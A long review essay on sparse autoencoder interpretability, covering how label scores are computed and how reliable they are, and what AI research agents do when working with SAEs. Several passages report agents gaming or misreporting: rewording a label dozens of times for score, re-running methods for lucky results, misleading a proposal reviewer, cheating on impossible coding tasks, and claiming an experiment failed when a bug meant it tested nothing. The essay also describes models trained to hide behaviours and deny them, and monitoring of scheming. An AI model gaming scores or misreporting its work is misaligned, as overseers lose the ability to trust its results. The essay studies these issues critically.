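Researchers often judge a dictionary by its average label score, with every latent counting equally. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this goes wrong. If a layer has N dimensions, a dictionary could use N latents to rebuild the activations, with no meaningful pattern in any of them, and devote all the others to particular pairs of adjacent words.

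For a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would have 129,024 word-pair latents and 2,048 meaningless ones. If the word-pair labels scored 0.95 and the others scored 0.5, the average would be 0.94, even though the meaningless latents would do nearly all of the reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active. If all 2,048 meaningless latents and one word-pair latent were active on a typical token, this weighted average would be 0.50.

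This dictionary is easy to recognize as a bad SAE because it isn't sparse. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a milder version of the problem. Some of their latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. When the team compared several designs, the equal averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that labels generally fitted less well as more latents were active per token.

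Weighting by frequency has a drawback for safety work. A latent for something rare and dangerous would barely affect the average, however bad its label was.

### Many latents with one label

A label can be accurate without identifying a latent, because it may fit other latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and measures it in 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents.

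Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85, which is like guessing among about seven latents.

The usual scores can't detect whether a label distinguishes a latent from its closest neighbours. If two latents have the same label and are active on the same test text, their scores must be identical. McCann proposes testing the label on text where either the latent or a close neighbour is active, but not both. If the label fits both equally well, the language model can only guess, and the score will be about 0.5. He hasn't yet tried this, and estimates that it would cost roughly 32 times as much as the usual detection score.

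The 82.1% figure probably isn't typical of whole dictionaries. The most common labels in the collection mostly concern singular and plural words, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma latents came from the same conceptual area. The "plural nouns" latents were also spread over two models and 18 layers or components, and different layers might well need separate latents for the same thing. He expects machine-written labels to repeat more often, but didn't test any. Human labels in the collection averaged three words, and many machine labels are much longer, so exact repeats could be rarer even if the labels were just as vague.

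The collisions within a single layer are more interesting. Ten latents at one location in a model had the label "she", and nine at one location had the label "he". The labels may have left out real differences, or the dictionary may have split one feature into many. We would notice this question only by comparing many labels, which is some evidence against premise 3, that more labels just add volume. Answering it would still require examining the latents and what the model does with them.

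### How reliable the scores are

Even when label scores measure something relevant, small differences between them may be noise. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Five runs of the label-score test on the same Gemma Scope SAE gave an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. With that much noise, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in the frozen-decoder experiment may therefore be real, although that experiment used a different setup and scored only 200 latents per SAE.

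A repeatable score can still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the four versions clearly enough to rule out chance, and the label score wasn't one of them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and one came from the editing test.

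Two other tests in the set did much worse, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how far researchers can reduce a classifier's bias by switching off the latents linked to it. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off latents linked to one category harms only the classifier for that category. At some settings, scores on this test fell as SAEs received more training.

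Probing scores tended to be higher for synthetic SAEs that recovered the true features more accurately. Chanin couldn't check label scores this way, because synthetic activations have no text to label. So we know roughly how noisy label scores are, but have no direct measurement of how well they track dictionary quality.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for more of the variation in label scores than the design of the SAE does. Comparing scores from two papers with different pipelines could therefore be misleading.

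Part of a score may not depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a small model trained on the test excerpts alone reached 83% of the score it reached when it also had the labels. How researchers construct the excerpts can reveal the answer. In a fuzzing test, for example, a marked phrase such as "tight end" may look more like a real activation than marks on "about" and "men", even to someone who doesn't know the label.

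This finding concerns how high the scores are and doesn't show that published rankings are wrong, since the same clues could raise every latent's score. The paper recommends treating a score as evidence for a label only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the label.

### Which errors the scores catch

Automated scores detect label errors better than other kinds of error, at least on a varied test set. They mainly fail on text that the test set leaves out, such as the French phrase that Kantamneni and colleagues' living-room latent missed.

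Scores can also detect a dictionary error if it makes a latent's activity incoherent. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, neurons in a language model designed so that few are active at once scored about 0.87, while those in ordinary versions of the model scored between 0.57 and 0.67. The fall in scores with a fixed encoder supports the same conclusion. Scores can still miss individual faulty latents, as they did for many in Kim and colleagues' reference set.

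Automated label scores can miss most of the disputed faults, because those faults leave latents looking coherent. Splitting a feature makes latents more specific, which may make them easier to label. A missing feature has no latent to score. With absorption, a latent fails to fire on some cases its label covers, and adding those exceptions to the label can raise the score without changing the dictionary. The risk grows when research agents try to raise the scores, because they can succeed without fixing the dictionary.

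Automated label scores cannot detect paradigm errors, because even a latent that covers one stretch of a curved concept can have an accurate label. Premise 2 is therefore right about paradigm errors and most of the disputed dictionary errors, but wrong about dictionaries whose latents have no coherent pattern.

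## What research agents do when given sparse autoencoders

In the standard pipeline, a language model only describes excerpts, so it can't test whether the dictionary is sound. A research agent has more freedom because it is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with software tools and reports the results, with little human steering. An agent that tests its own guesses might notice that a latent is a poor unit, or that the whole dictionary is flawed, but it might instead just get better at raising label scores.

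Which of these happens matters for premise 4, the claim that delegated systems don't do the conceptual work that would expose a faulty foundation. So far, agents have mostly worked within the method researchers gave them. But researchers have rarely let them do anything else, and an agent's failure to reject SAEs is weak evidence for the premise when the task doesn't allow that answer.

### Agents that test their labels

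Parkhamchuk and Payne checked EleutherAI's labels for 50 latents. They wanted each label to be short, to cover most of the latent's activity, including weak activations, and to clearly state its limits and any effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the latent, even though the latent's effect on the next token seemed to explain it better. Two were false, and three were unclear or much too long.

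They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent could sample excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, write its own test sentences, steer the model being studied, score a draft label and save notes. For one latent that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they didn't activate the latent, and worked out that the latent responded to recorded evidence.

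Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability experts to label latents, using a website where they could test prompts and steer the model. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on the 27 latents that all three methods labelled. The embedding score is a third test, based on numerical representations of the label and the text.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
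|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent and the pipeline each had the best label for 13 latents and the experts for one, so the small gap between the first two means little. The experts' low scores are more surprising. One expert labeled a latent as active on "so" in "so far", on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while the pipeline's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think such qualifications confused the scoring model, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might have applied the longer label correctly.

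About 15% of the latents examined were best explained by their effect on the output, and the agent had a steering tool for studying them. It rarely used the tool, because what it learned from steering didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. An expert worked out that one latent predicts words related to applications, and this label scored 55% on detection. The pipeline's label for the same latent described the input text instead and scored 85.5%.

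The agent first suspected that another latent had several unrelated meanings, which would be an error in the dictionary. It tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. Its task was to write a label, and reporting a dictionary error wouldn't have improved its score.

The researchers also contributed to this. As they revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the pipeline's, because those scored well. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and the pipeline.

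Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the dictionary is the limit. A latent produced by splitting or absorption may have no short label that fits all its activity, however careful the investigator is. They call their evidence for this weak. The best score for each latent averaged 91.6% when at least half of the latent's activity fell on one token, and 76.7% when no token had as much as a tenth. Muddled latents would fit this pattern, but so would abstract ones, such as a theme that many words can express. Each group also contained only five latents. The experts' results suggest a problem with the scoring at least as much as with the dictionary.

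The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, whereas Andrylie and colleagues paid about $0.09 per latent for a one-shot label and two scores. At the agent's prices, labelling a dictionary of 131,072 latents would cost between $51,000 and $223,000.

### A reported gain that may be partly luck

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports better results from a similar loop. The agent starts with a one-shot label and writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that shouldn't. It runs these through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 79% of latents when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

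These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. With Claude 4 Sonnet, revised labels ranked first for 50 of 60 latents, compared with 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first more often than any single revision.

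The 80% figure assumes that luck affects each label separately. Revisions of the same label tend to be alike, which would lower the figure, so there may still be some real improvement. But the measurements are noisy. Two nearly identical labels for one latent described informal French in discussions of technology. In the first label's test texts, the latent was much more active on text that fit the label than on other text (an effect size of 2.53), but in the second label's test texts it was less active on text that fit (−0.72). A fairer test would compare the original label with the agent's final choice on new text.

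The agent does seem to have helped with that latent. The original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but omitted the French, which all four revisions mentioned.

If labels with clearly different meanings do about equally well, the agent flags the latent as polysemantic and lists them all. It did this for a latent whose leading labels were "coding snippets and equations" and a description of medical research terms. This warns users about one kind of dictionary error, but only because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando designed the system to do so.

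Their system doesn't need an SAE. They also ran it on the neurons of a small model trained so that most of its weights are zero, and it found two of the four neurons that researchers had earlier identified by hand. It didn't compare neurons with latents or recommend either, because the researchers choose the units before the agent starts.

The loop costs about 34 times as much as a one-shot label, but still only $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that each latent would cost about $0.12 with GPT-5.4.

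*From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that interprets both the text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the output. This addresses one of the gaps that Parkhamchuk and Payne found. Here too, people noticed the gap and changed what the agent was supposed to explain.

### When the published explanation is the right answer

Researchers could avoid label scores by checking whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and found several problems. They worked on circuits, groups of a model's own components that carry out a task together. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied components from six published analyses. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens.

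The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. A second language model then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. They often matched, but the agent performed no better overall than a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental results and ran no experiments of its own.

Some of this agreement could come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known circuit without giving it any data, it named individual heads and described what they do. It could also guess the general workings of another circuit. To test how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance on the well-known circuit fell substantially only once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory therefore can't fully explain the performance, though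 it may have helped when less of the data was scrambled.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The agent had found a reason to doubt the published explanation, but this would be scored as a mistake in a test based on matching such explanations.

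This is a limited counterexample to premise 4. The agent's evidence conflicted with the description of a component, which is closer to a label error than a dictionary error, and the researchers did the broader check. But it suggests that agents can produce results that contradict accepted findings, and that the usual way of grading them may hide this.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A grouping of heads is good if swaps within a group change the output little and swaps between groups change it more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the well-known circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. They present the test as a proof of concept.

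### An agent that improves the autoencoder

Labelling agents have to accept the dictionary as it is. In March 2026, an interpretability researcher instead asked Claude Opus 4.6 to design a better SAE. The researcher used a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 known features, some arranged in hierarchies and some that tend to occur together. Training an SAE on it took about 20 minutes. Claude repeatedly picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result.

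The main score was F1, which is high when latents are active if and only if their features are present. The best existing design, a Matryoshka SAE, scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. Linear probes trained with the true answers also scored 0.97, and the researcher hadn't thought an SAE could match them.

Some of the improvements came from options already in the researcher's code or from the researcher's suggestions. But Claude had the most striking idea without any hint, by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary SAE works out the strengths of its latents in a single step. Claude's version then rebuilds the activation, measures the error and uses it to correct the strengths. Leaving out some details, the correction is

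z ← cut-off(z + ηW(h − ĥ))

Here h − ĥ is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, W is the encoder matrix, and η sets the size of the correction.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a dictionary has two overlapping directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. Only the first feature is present, so the activation is (1, 0). On the first pass, the latents get strengths of 1 and 0.6, because the second direction overlaps with the first. The reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), so the error is (−0.36, −0.48). With η set to 1, the correction lowers the second latent by 0.6, to zero. It also lowers the first to 0.64, which is too low, but only the correct latent is still active.

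The weakness of the one-step encoder was already known, and Claude found a way to address it. So an agent can help repair dictionary errors, at least when it has a score that measures them.

It's unclear whether the repair works on real language models. The new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark, and at lower settings the researcher couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. Testing a single change properly on a language model can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Even on the synthetic data, using more than three corrections explained more of the variance but made the latents match the true features less well.

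The researcher compared Claude to a very fast master's student who needs some guidance. Claude was too confident in its conclusions. In one case, a bug kept an experiment from testing anything, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. It also kept building on the first things that worked and needed encouragement to try something very different.

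In the discussion, one commenter reported that a group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task using a different approach. Another warned that many gains from automated research are probably noise, since agents can try far more ideas than people and some will score well by chance. The researcher agreed that this had probably happened to some extent and planned to test the design on a range of synthetic models.

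The benchmark couldn't have revealed a paradigm error, because its designers built the data from sparse linear features and the task was to find those features with an SAE. Claude could have discovered that SAEs recover such features badly, but it couldn't have discovered that language models lack them.

### How automated researchers choose methods elsewhere

An agent that keeps using SAEs may be following the literature, or it may have seen no evidence that something else works better. These explanations are easier to tell apart in a field that has established tests and where agents can choose their methods freely. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on an experiment at Anthropic under these conditions.

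Researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would fix ten alignment failures in small open models. One was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another one hidden.

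The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to larger models. Their best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures that had human proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' best result for each failure came from about 150 attempts. However, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

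The agents' proposals varied little. For sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. If agents approached interpretability in the same way, most would probably start with SAEs because the literature on them is large, and they might repeat its mistakes.

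But the agents did change course on two of the failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, where they moved from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it scored better. They also became more original in two extra runs where a language model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations that nobody had used to select methods, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

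So the 98% figure shows what agents do when a familiar method keeps raising the score and nobody asks for a new one, not that they can't think of other methods.

The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier result, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the reported methods involved cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, since the agents' intentions still tend to appear in their written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

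Re-running a method until it scores well by chance is similar to rewording a label 45 times to gain 2%, although nobody described the labelling agent as cheating. Both can raise the score without improving the work.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The agents have nothing to improve where no such test exists. Most disputes about SAEs lack one, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

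### Searching for a latent that may not exist

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (September 2026) had more capable agents look for latents themselves. They gave ten agents 20 tasks each. In each task, the agent had to find which of the 131,072 latents in a dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B best represents a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or weather forecasts. The agent could write texts and see which latents were active on them, and it had to submit exactly one latent.

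Each submission received three scores. The rank score measures how strongly the latent is active on text about the concept, relative to the rest of the dictionary and to a reference latent chosen in advance. The selectivity score measures how well the latent separates such text from similar or unrelated text:

selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

with negative values counted as zero. The steering score measures how much the latent makes Gemma's answers express the concept, beyond what happens with no steering or with a random direction.

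The best agent overall, built on Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 across the three scores, compared with 85.6 for the reference latents. Agents came close to the reference latents on selectivity, where the best scored 92.9 against 98.9. They were much worse at steering, where the best scored 31.5 against 57.8.

The design of the benchmark may explain some of the gap. The researchers had used the evaluation texts to check the reference latents, but the agents never saw those texts. The agents also had no steering tool during their search, so they couldn't test what a latent does to the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent neglected the steering tool it had, but these agents' steering scores are little indication of whether they would have used the results of such tests.

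Other mistakes were plainly failures of judgement. While looking for a latent for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible tests in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but chose a latent that was more active on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a latent for descriptions of clinical symptoms even though it was strongly active on a medical history that mentioned none, and dismissed this result as negligible in its report.

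The same agents could also reason well. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate latent for cats on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it was active on both, and rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". Agents built on models that do better on general benchmarks tended to score higher here (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

No amount of skill would have let an agent report a fault in the dictionary, though. The task assumes that a suitable latent exists and that one is enough. The Portuguese task shows what this leaves out:

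| Agent that chose the latent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same as the reference) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 13.9 |

The first three agents found three different latents, and steering with any of them made Gemma answer in Portuguese. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent separated Portuguese from other text perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, but it scored low overall because it was only weakly active.

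One dictionary has at least three latents that seem to work for Portuguese, which matters for the question of whether latents are the model's own units. The dictionary may have split one feature, or Gemma may represent several related things, such as the language of the input and the language it is about to write. The benchmark can't reward an agent for raising this question. To test whether agents raise it, Tan and colleagues could remove the reference latent from some dictionaries, or add a near-copy, and allow agents to answer that no single latent is right.

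### Agents that are free to ignore SAEs

Making a method optional is a fairer test of whether an agent will abandon it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny having them. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and guessed its hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time to find out which tools helped.

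With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. SAEs helped little with any type of model. The most useful tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Part of the problem may be how agents use the SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used a tool, sometimes couldn't distinguish a useful result from noise, and sometimes had the right evidence but didn't turn it into a hypothesis. An agent that ignores latents for these reasons hasn't judged them to be unhelpful.

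*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real rejection. It trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. An interpretability system saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the others. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, the system's accuracy was 75.0% without a tool and 74.9% with an SAE-based one. A method that traces how much each part of the input contributed to the decision raised accuracy to 79.7%.

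Zhong and colleagues then asked a research agent, Claude Code, to improve the system. The agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. It noticed without help that its quick tests were unreliable, because the same code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next, and switched to a larger test.

After 49 experiments, the researchers encouraged the agent to look for ground-breaking ideas from first principles. It spent four and a half hours trying SAE latents, attention weights, linear probes and other internal signals, but dropped them all because they lowered the score. The final version relied mainly on better use of the tracing method and better instructions for the language model that inferred the rule. On new models, it was only one to two percentage points more accurate than the tracing method alone.

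An agent abandoned SAEs when the goal didn't mention them and a better alternative was available, reasoning much as Google DeepMind's team had in 2025. But the agent had no prior commitment to SAEs, and it tried them only after people had pushed it to stop making small adjustments. It also discarded more than 45 variations without discovering a new source of information about the models.

The agent also didn't explain why SAEs failed. Zhong and colleagues investigated that themselves and found that the SAE-based signals were no better than chance at showing whether a fact was part of a model's rule. That result doesn't settle whether the dictionary was at fault. The signals depended on automated labels, since they counted a latent only if its label mentioned the fact. The SAEs also came from Gemma Scope and were trained before Gemma learned any of these rules. An agent could have tested both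 explanations, for example by choosing latents with labelled data or by retraining the SAEs, but it was told only to make the predictions more accurate.

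## Whether delegation hides shared errors and whether only people can expose them

Nothing suggests that the agents that worked with SAEs were trying to hide anything. But in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argue that honest research of this kind could still mislead people badly. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. That research feeds into an overall assessment of how likely the new agents are to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could look convincing and be wrong even if no agent had sabotaged anything.

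If they are right, this supports premise 3 of the argument against scaling up, that more labels add confidence without testing the foundation. Premise 4 is that only people do the conceptual work that would expose a fault. Assessing it requires different evidence, and some of the best comes from outside interpretability.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an artificial test reveals about a model in real use. Deciding whether a latent is a unit of the model looks like another.

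If people train agents on these tasks by rewarding work that reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they miss. Suppose that agents write 100 flawed papers, 90 with ordinary flaws that reviewers catch nine times out of ten, and 10 with persuasive flaws that they catch one time in ten. Then 9 + 9 = 18 flawed papers pass review. If training on approval changes the mix to 50 of each kind, the agents still write 100 flawed papers, but 5 + 45 = 50 of them pass.

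Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in agents. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who is used to human mistakes might not check for this. Agents also produce more work, which means more errors in total and less time to review each paper. Some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

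A flaw in a measure can do more damage than a flaw in a single paper, because it carries over to every later project that optimizes for that measure. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what will happen when agents start to design the measures. But people can cause the same problem. They designed label scores, and agents then worked to raise them with little regard for what the scores leave out.

Much of this is a prediction. As evidence that current models produce misleading work, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they write that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They argue plausibly that errors in automated research will be harder to spot than errors in human research, but they don't measure the difference.

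They accept that later experiments usually expose errors in science. They worry that for a safety assessment this may happen too late, since people could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Research on SAEs has mostly been able to correct its errors before they did serious harm. When SAEs did badly at practical tasks, the result was some wasted effort. The consequences would be more serious if a developer released a dangerous model because none of its latents had a worrying label.

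### What a million correlated results are worth

Results that are each sound can still mislead people who combine them carelessly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each report evidence that a new agent isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten papers has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is false, and that if it is, all ten would clear any agent, scheming or not. The chance that all ten would wrongly clear a scheming agent is then at least one in ten.

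A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly volume stops helping. Let n results estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two results. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent results, r is 0 and the variance is just σ²/n. The n correlated results are therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

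independent ones. The table gives this number for several values of n and r.

| Results | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At r = 0.1, ten results count as 5.3 independent results, and a million count as 10. No number of results can count as more than 1/r, because averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each result but not the error they share. Someone who already has a hundred such results would gain less evidence from a million more than from a single result whose errors were unrelated to the others.

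Bowkis and colleagues don't give this formula or a value for r, so 0.1 is only an illustration. They also point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent papers would be.

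Premise 3 depends on which question the results are meant to answer. A million labels describe a million different latents, and an error about television nouns is mostly unrelated to an error about chess pieces. As a catalogue of what each latent responds to, the labels may therefore provide nearly as much evidence as their number suggests. But if the question is whether the latents are the model's own units, the scores share almost all of their possible error, because every one is computed with the dictionary taken as given. With r close to 1, a million scores provide about as much evidence as one, and that evidence is weak because latents from random networks can also score well.

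The formula applies to people as well as agents, though. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlation: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and everyone shares assumptions and methods. If a hundred human teams all train SAEs, their results are already correlated because they share assumptions and methods. Delegation makes this worse to the extent that agents are less varied than the people they replace. The proposals for reducing sycophancy suggest that they can be, since 98% used one published technique.

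So premise 3 is right about evidence, but its criticism applies to anyone who repeats one kind of test. The remedy is a different kind of test. Someone has to think of that test, which leads to premise 4.

### Work that experiments can correct

Those who expect agents to be worse at this usually argue that conceptual work gives an agent nothing to learn from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measure has improved. In "normal science", a term he uses more loosely than Kuhn did, they can run experiments or check a proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work. His main examples are philosophy, attempts to predict the long-term future, and some political debates.

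This classification depends on whether a test is available by the time people have to judge the work, not on how much insight the work demands. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

By this standard, raising a label score is number-go-up work, and checking whether steering with a latent changes the model's behavior as its label predicts is normal science. Whether latents are the units the model itself uses is at least partly a conceptual question, because nobody has a list of true features to compare them with.

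Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments can correct, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is of this kind. One of his examples is analyzing circuits inside a language model, since researchers can test their account of the model by intervening on it. He also thinks researchers who study AI models have better experimental access to their subject than biologists or neuroscientists do, because they can inspect and change anything inside a model and run tests at computer speed. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about people's ability to judge alignment research, seems to make an exception for interpretability, on the grounds that people can see the results and verify that they are good.

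The history of SAEs is a reason not to be too confident here. Researchers had complete access to the models and could read every activation, but they still spent years unsure whether their results were good, because they didn't know what a correct description of those activations would look like.

This is one case of the general objection that ordinary science depends on concepts too. Training an SAE is an experiment, but someone first had to decide to look for the sparsest description. Someone also had to decide that a latent with a good label counts as a success, and what to compare it with. An agent that runs thousands of experiments based on these decisions gets plenty of feedback, but none on whether the decisions were right.

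Carlsmith's definition allows for some of this, since he accepts that all experimental results need interpretation and that conceptual questions sometimes become testable later. The assumption about sparsity became testable once researchers built artificial data with known features. But this means the boundary between conceptual and experimental work moves whenever someone invents a good test, and inventing the test may be the hardest part.

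Carlsmith's distinction also supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because he thinks people are bad at evaluating conceptual research, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy suggest. That makes it hard to train agents to do such research or to know when to trust them, but it doesn't mean that people are good at it. He also finds current AI models decent at philosophy, and isn't sure that conceptual research will be harder to automate than experiments.

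### How the faults of SAEs came to light

If exposing faulty foundations requires conceptual work by people, the history of SAE research should show it. The table sorts the main faults by how researchers found them. Some could go in more than one group, because researchers often suspected a problem before they tested for it.

| Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| One activation can have several sparse descriptions | Mathematical argument |
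| A model may compute things that no list of directions would describe | Conceptual argument |
| Models arrange some concepts along curves | An idea about geometry, followed by experiments |
| Absorption | Comparison with a linear probe |
| Missing features | Comparison of small and large dictionaries |
| Dependence on the seed | Comparison of two training runs |
| Weak results in detection and steering | Comparison with simpler tools |
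| Good label scores where a network has learned nothing | The automated pipeline, run on random networks |

Half of the items on the list are comparisons. Most are ones a careful researcher in any field might make, such as repeating the procedure with a different seed, changing the size, or trying a simpler method. They don't require a new theory of what a feature is. An agent could run any of them from a checklist, and several require little more than training another SAE.

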